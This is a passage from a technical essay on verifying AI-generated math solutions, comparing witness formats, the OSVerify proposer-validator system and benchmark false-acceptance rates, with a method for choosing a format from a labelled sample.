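This is one divided by the long-run accuracy from before, so the goal is the same except that *a* now has a minimum. That minimum can reverse the choice of format. If the verifier has to keep at least 90% of the right answers, Claude on Natural Questions meets the minimum with bare answers (91%) but not with the reasoning (56%).

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, uses a proposer to list possible errors and a validator to judge them. The proposer reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with access to the full text. The validator receives the problem, the solution and one suspected error, and judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or fatal. The system rejects the solution if the share of "fatal" verdicts on any one error passes a threshold.

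A suspected error is also a kind of witness, for the claim that a solution is wrong. It gives the verifier something specific to check, as the factors 13 and 17 do for the claim that 221 is not prime. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 at separating fatal errors from harmless ones, but 0.68 at separating wrong solutions from right ones. Part of that gap could come from the two tests using different items.

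The table gives false acceptance rates when the verifier may reject at most 5% of correct solutions. "Repeated verdicts" means that the verifier judges the whole solution 16 times, and a threshold on the share of rejections decides the result. The last column shows OSVerify after Nie and colleagues trained the validator on labelled errors.

| Benchmark | Right solutions | Repeated verdicts | OSVerify | With trained validator |
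|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 50 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 37 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

If 5% of the submitted solutions are right and the rates from the last row apply, an expert without a verifier has to read 20 solutions for each right one. Repeated verdicts reduce this to about 14, OSVerify to about 9.4 and the trained version to about 8.5. OSVerify also did better than repeated verdicts at every token budget tested on FirstProof-Eval, so the gain doesn't come only from using more tokens.

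The 5% limit might not hold for new solutions, because Nie and colleagues set the threshold on the same solutions that they scored. The sample is also small. With 35 right solutions, the limit allows only one rejection, and even a verifier that rejects none of them might have a true rejection rate of 8%. The table's numbers of right solutions come from Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026); Liu also helped develop OSVerify. In Putnam100, the right solutions are official ones and the wrong ones come from language models, so a validator trained on similar material could learn to recognise who wrote a solution instead of checking it. Training helped much less on the other two benchmarks. It cut false acceptances by about 4 points on FirstProof-Eval and raised them slightly on Hard2Verify.

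OSVerify's validator can also check the errors found by another method. On Hard2Verify, applying it to the errors found by Pseudo-Formalization raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 89.6% to 94.4% under the 5% limit, and from 0% to 92.6% when the verifier was not allowed to reject any right solutions. So dividing a proof into modules and validating each objection seem to work well together, though the result is for one model on one benchmark.

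### Choosing a format from a labelled sample

This suggests comparing the formats on the system's own questions before choosing one. The steps are simple, but the labelling takes work.

1. **Decide what happens after each verdict.** The system may try again, return the answer, return nothing or call an expert. Put a rough cost on accepting a wrong answer and on rejecting a right one.
2. **Label a sample.** Take real questions and the generator's real answers, several per question, and have someone establish which are right. Wrong answers from another model won't do, because they may be easier or harder to catch.
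3. **Show every answer in every format.** Keep the answer, the verifier and the prompt the same, and let the verifier reason before it decides. Otherwise an explanation may look useful only because it replaces working that the verifier had no room to do.
4. **Count both kinds of acceptance.** Work out *a* and *b* for each format, and *g* as well if the format changes how the generator solves the problem.
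5. **Count the cost.** Include writing the witness, reading it, repeated calls and any program that a person has to write.
6. **Compare the formats on the outcome from step 1**, then test the winner on fresh questions.

The next table shows an invented case in which 40% of the generator's answers are right. The units listed cover one proposal and its check, and the system can use 12 units per question. The last column is for one proposal per question and weights both kinds of mistake equally.

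| Format | *a* | *b* | Cost | Accuracy with 12 units | Mistaken verdicts per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80% | 30% | 1 | 64% | 26 |
| Explanation | 92% | 45% | 1.5 | 58% | 30 |
| Explanation in modules | 85% | 15% | 4 | 66% | 15 |
| Certificate | 60% | 0% | 2 | 85% | 16 |

A system that can retry should use certificates, even though the generator can't prove 40% of its right answers. With one attempt per question, modules are slightly better. If an expert reads the answers that pass and the verifier has to accept 90% of the right ones, only ordinary explanations meet that requirement, though they score worst in the other two columns.

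The sample has to be large enough to measure *b* precisely, since *b* often matters most. If a verifier accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5.5% and 17%. In the factoring example, the long-run accuracy would then be between 18% and 40%. Comparing formats on the same answers helps, because the difficulty of the answers then affects every format alike.

The planner doesn't need exact forecasts, because it only has to rank the options, and an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking. Iyengar built a tool that uses a small labelled sample to choose the models, the number of proposals and the amount of checking. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. His options did not include the format of the witness, but a format could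 be added as another verifier with its own rates and cost. Replaying the labelled answers question by question, as one version of his tool does, is also safer than putting averages into the formula, because averages hide the questions that the generator never gets right.

Accounting for computing requirements can change the ranking of formats considerably. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that beating a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computing per question. They combined many imperfect verifiers, weighted by estimated accuracy, and then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing spent on verification by up to 99.97%. A format that requires a lot of computing may therefore be practical if it is used to train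 a small verifier, though nobody seems to have tried this with different witness formats.

Having a model write the checking program can also save resources, but the program needs the same test as any other verifier. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that such programs err mainly by rejecting correct work. A system that can try again may tolerate these errors if the program accepts at least one correct answer to each question.
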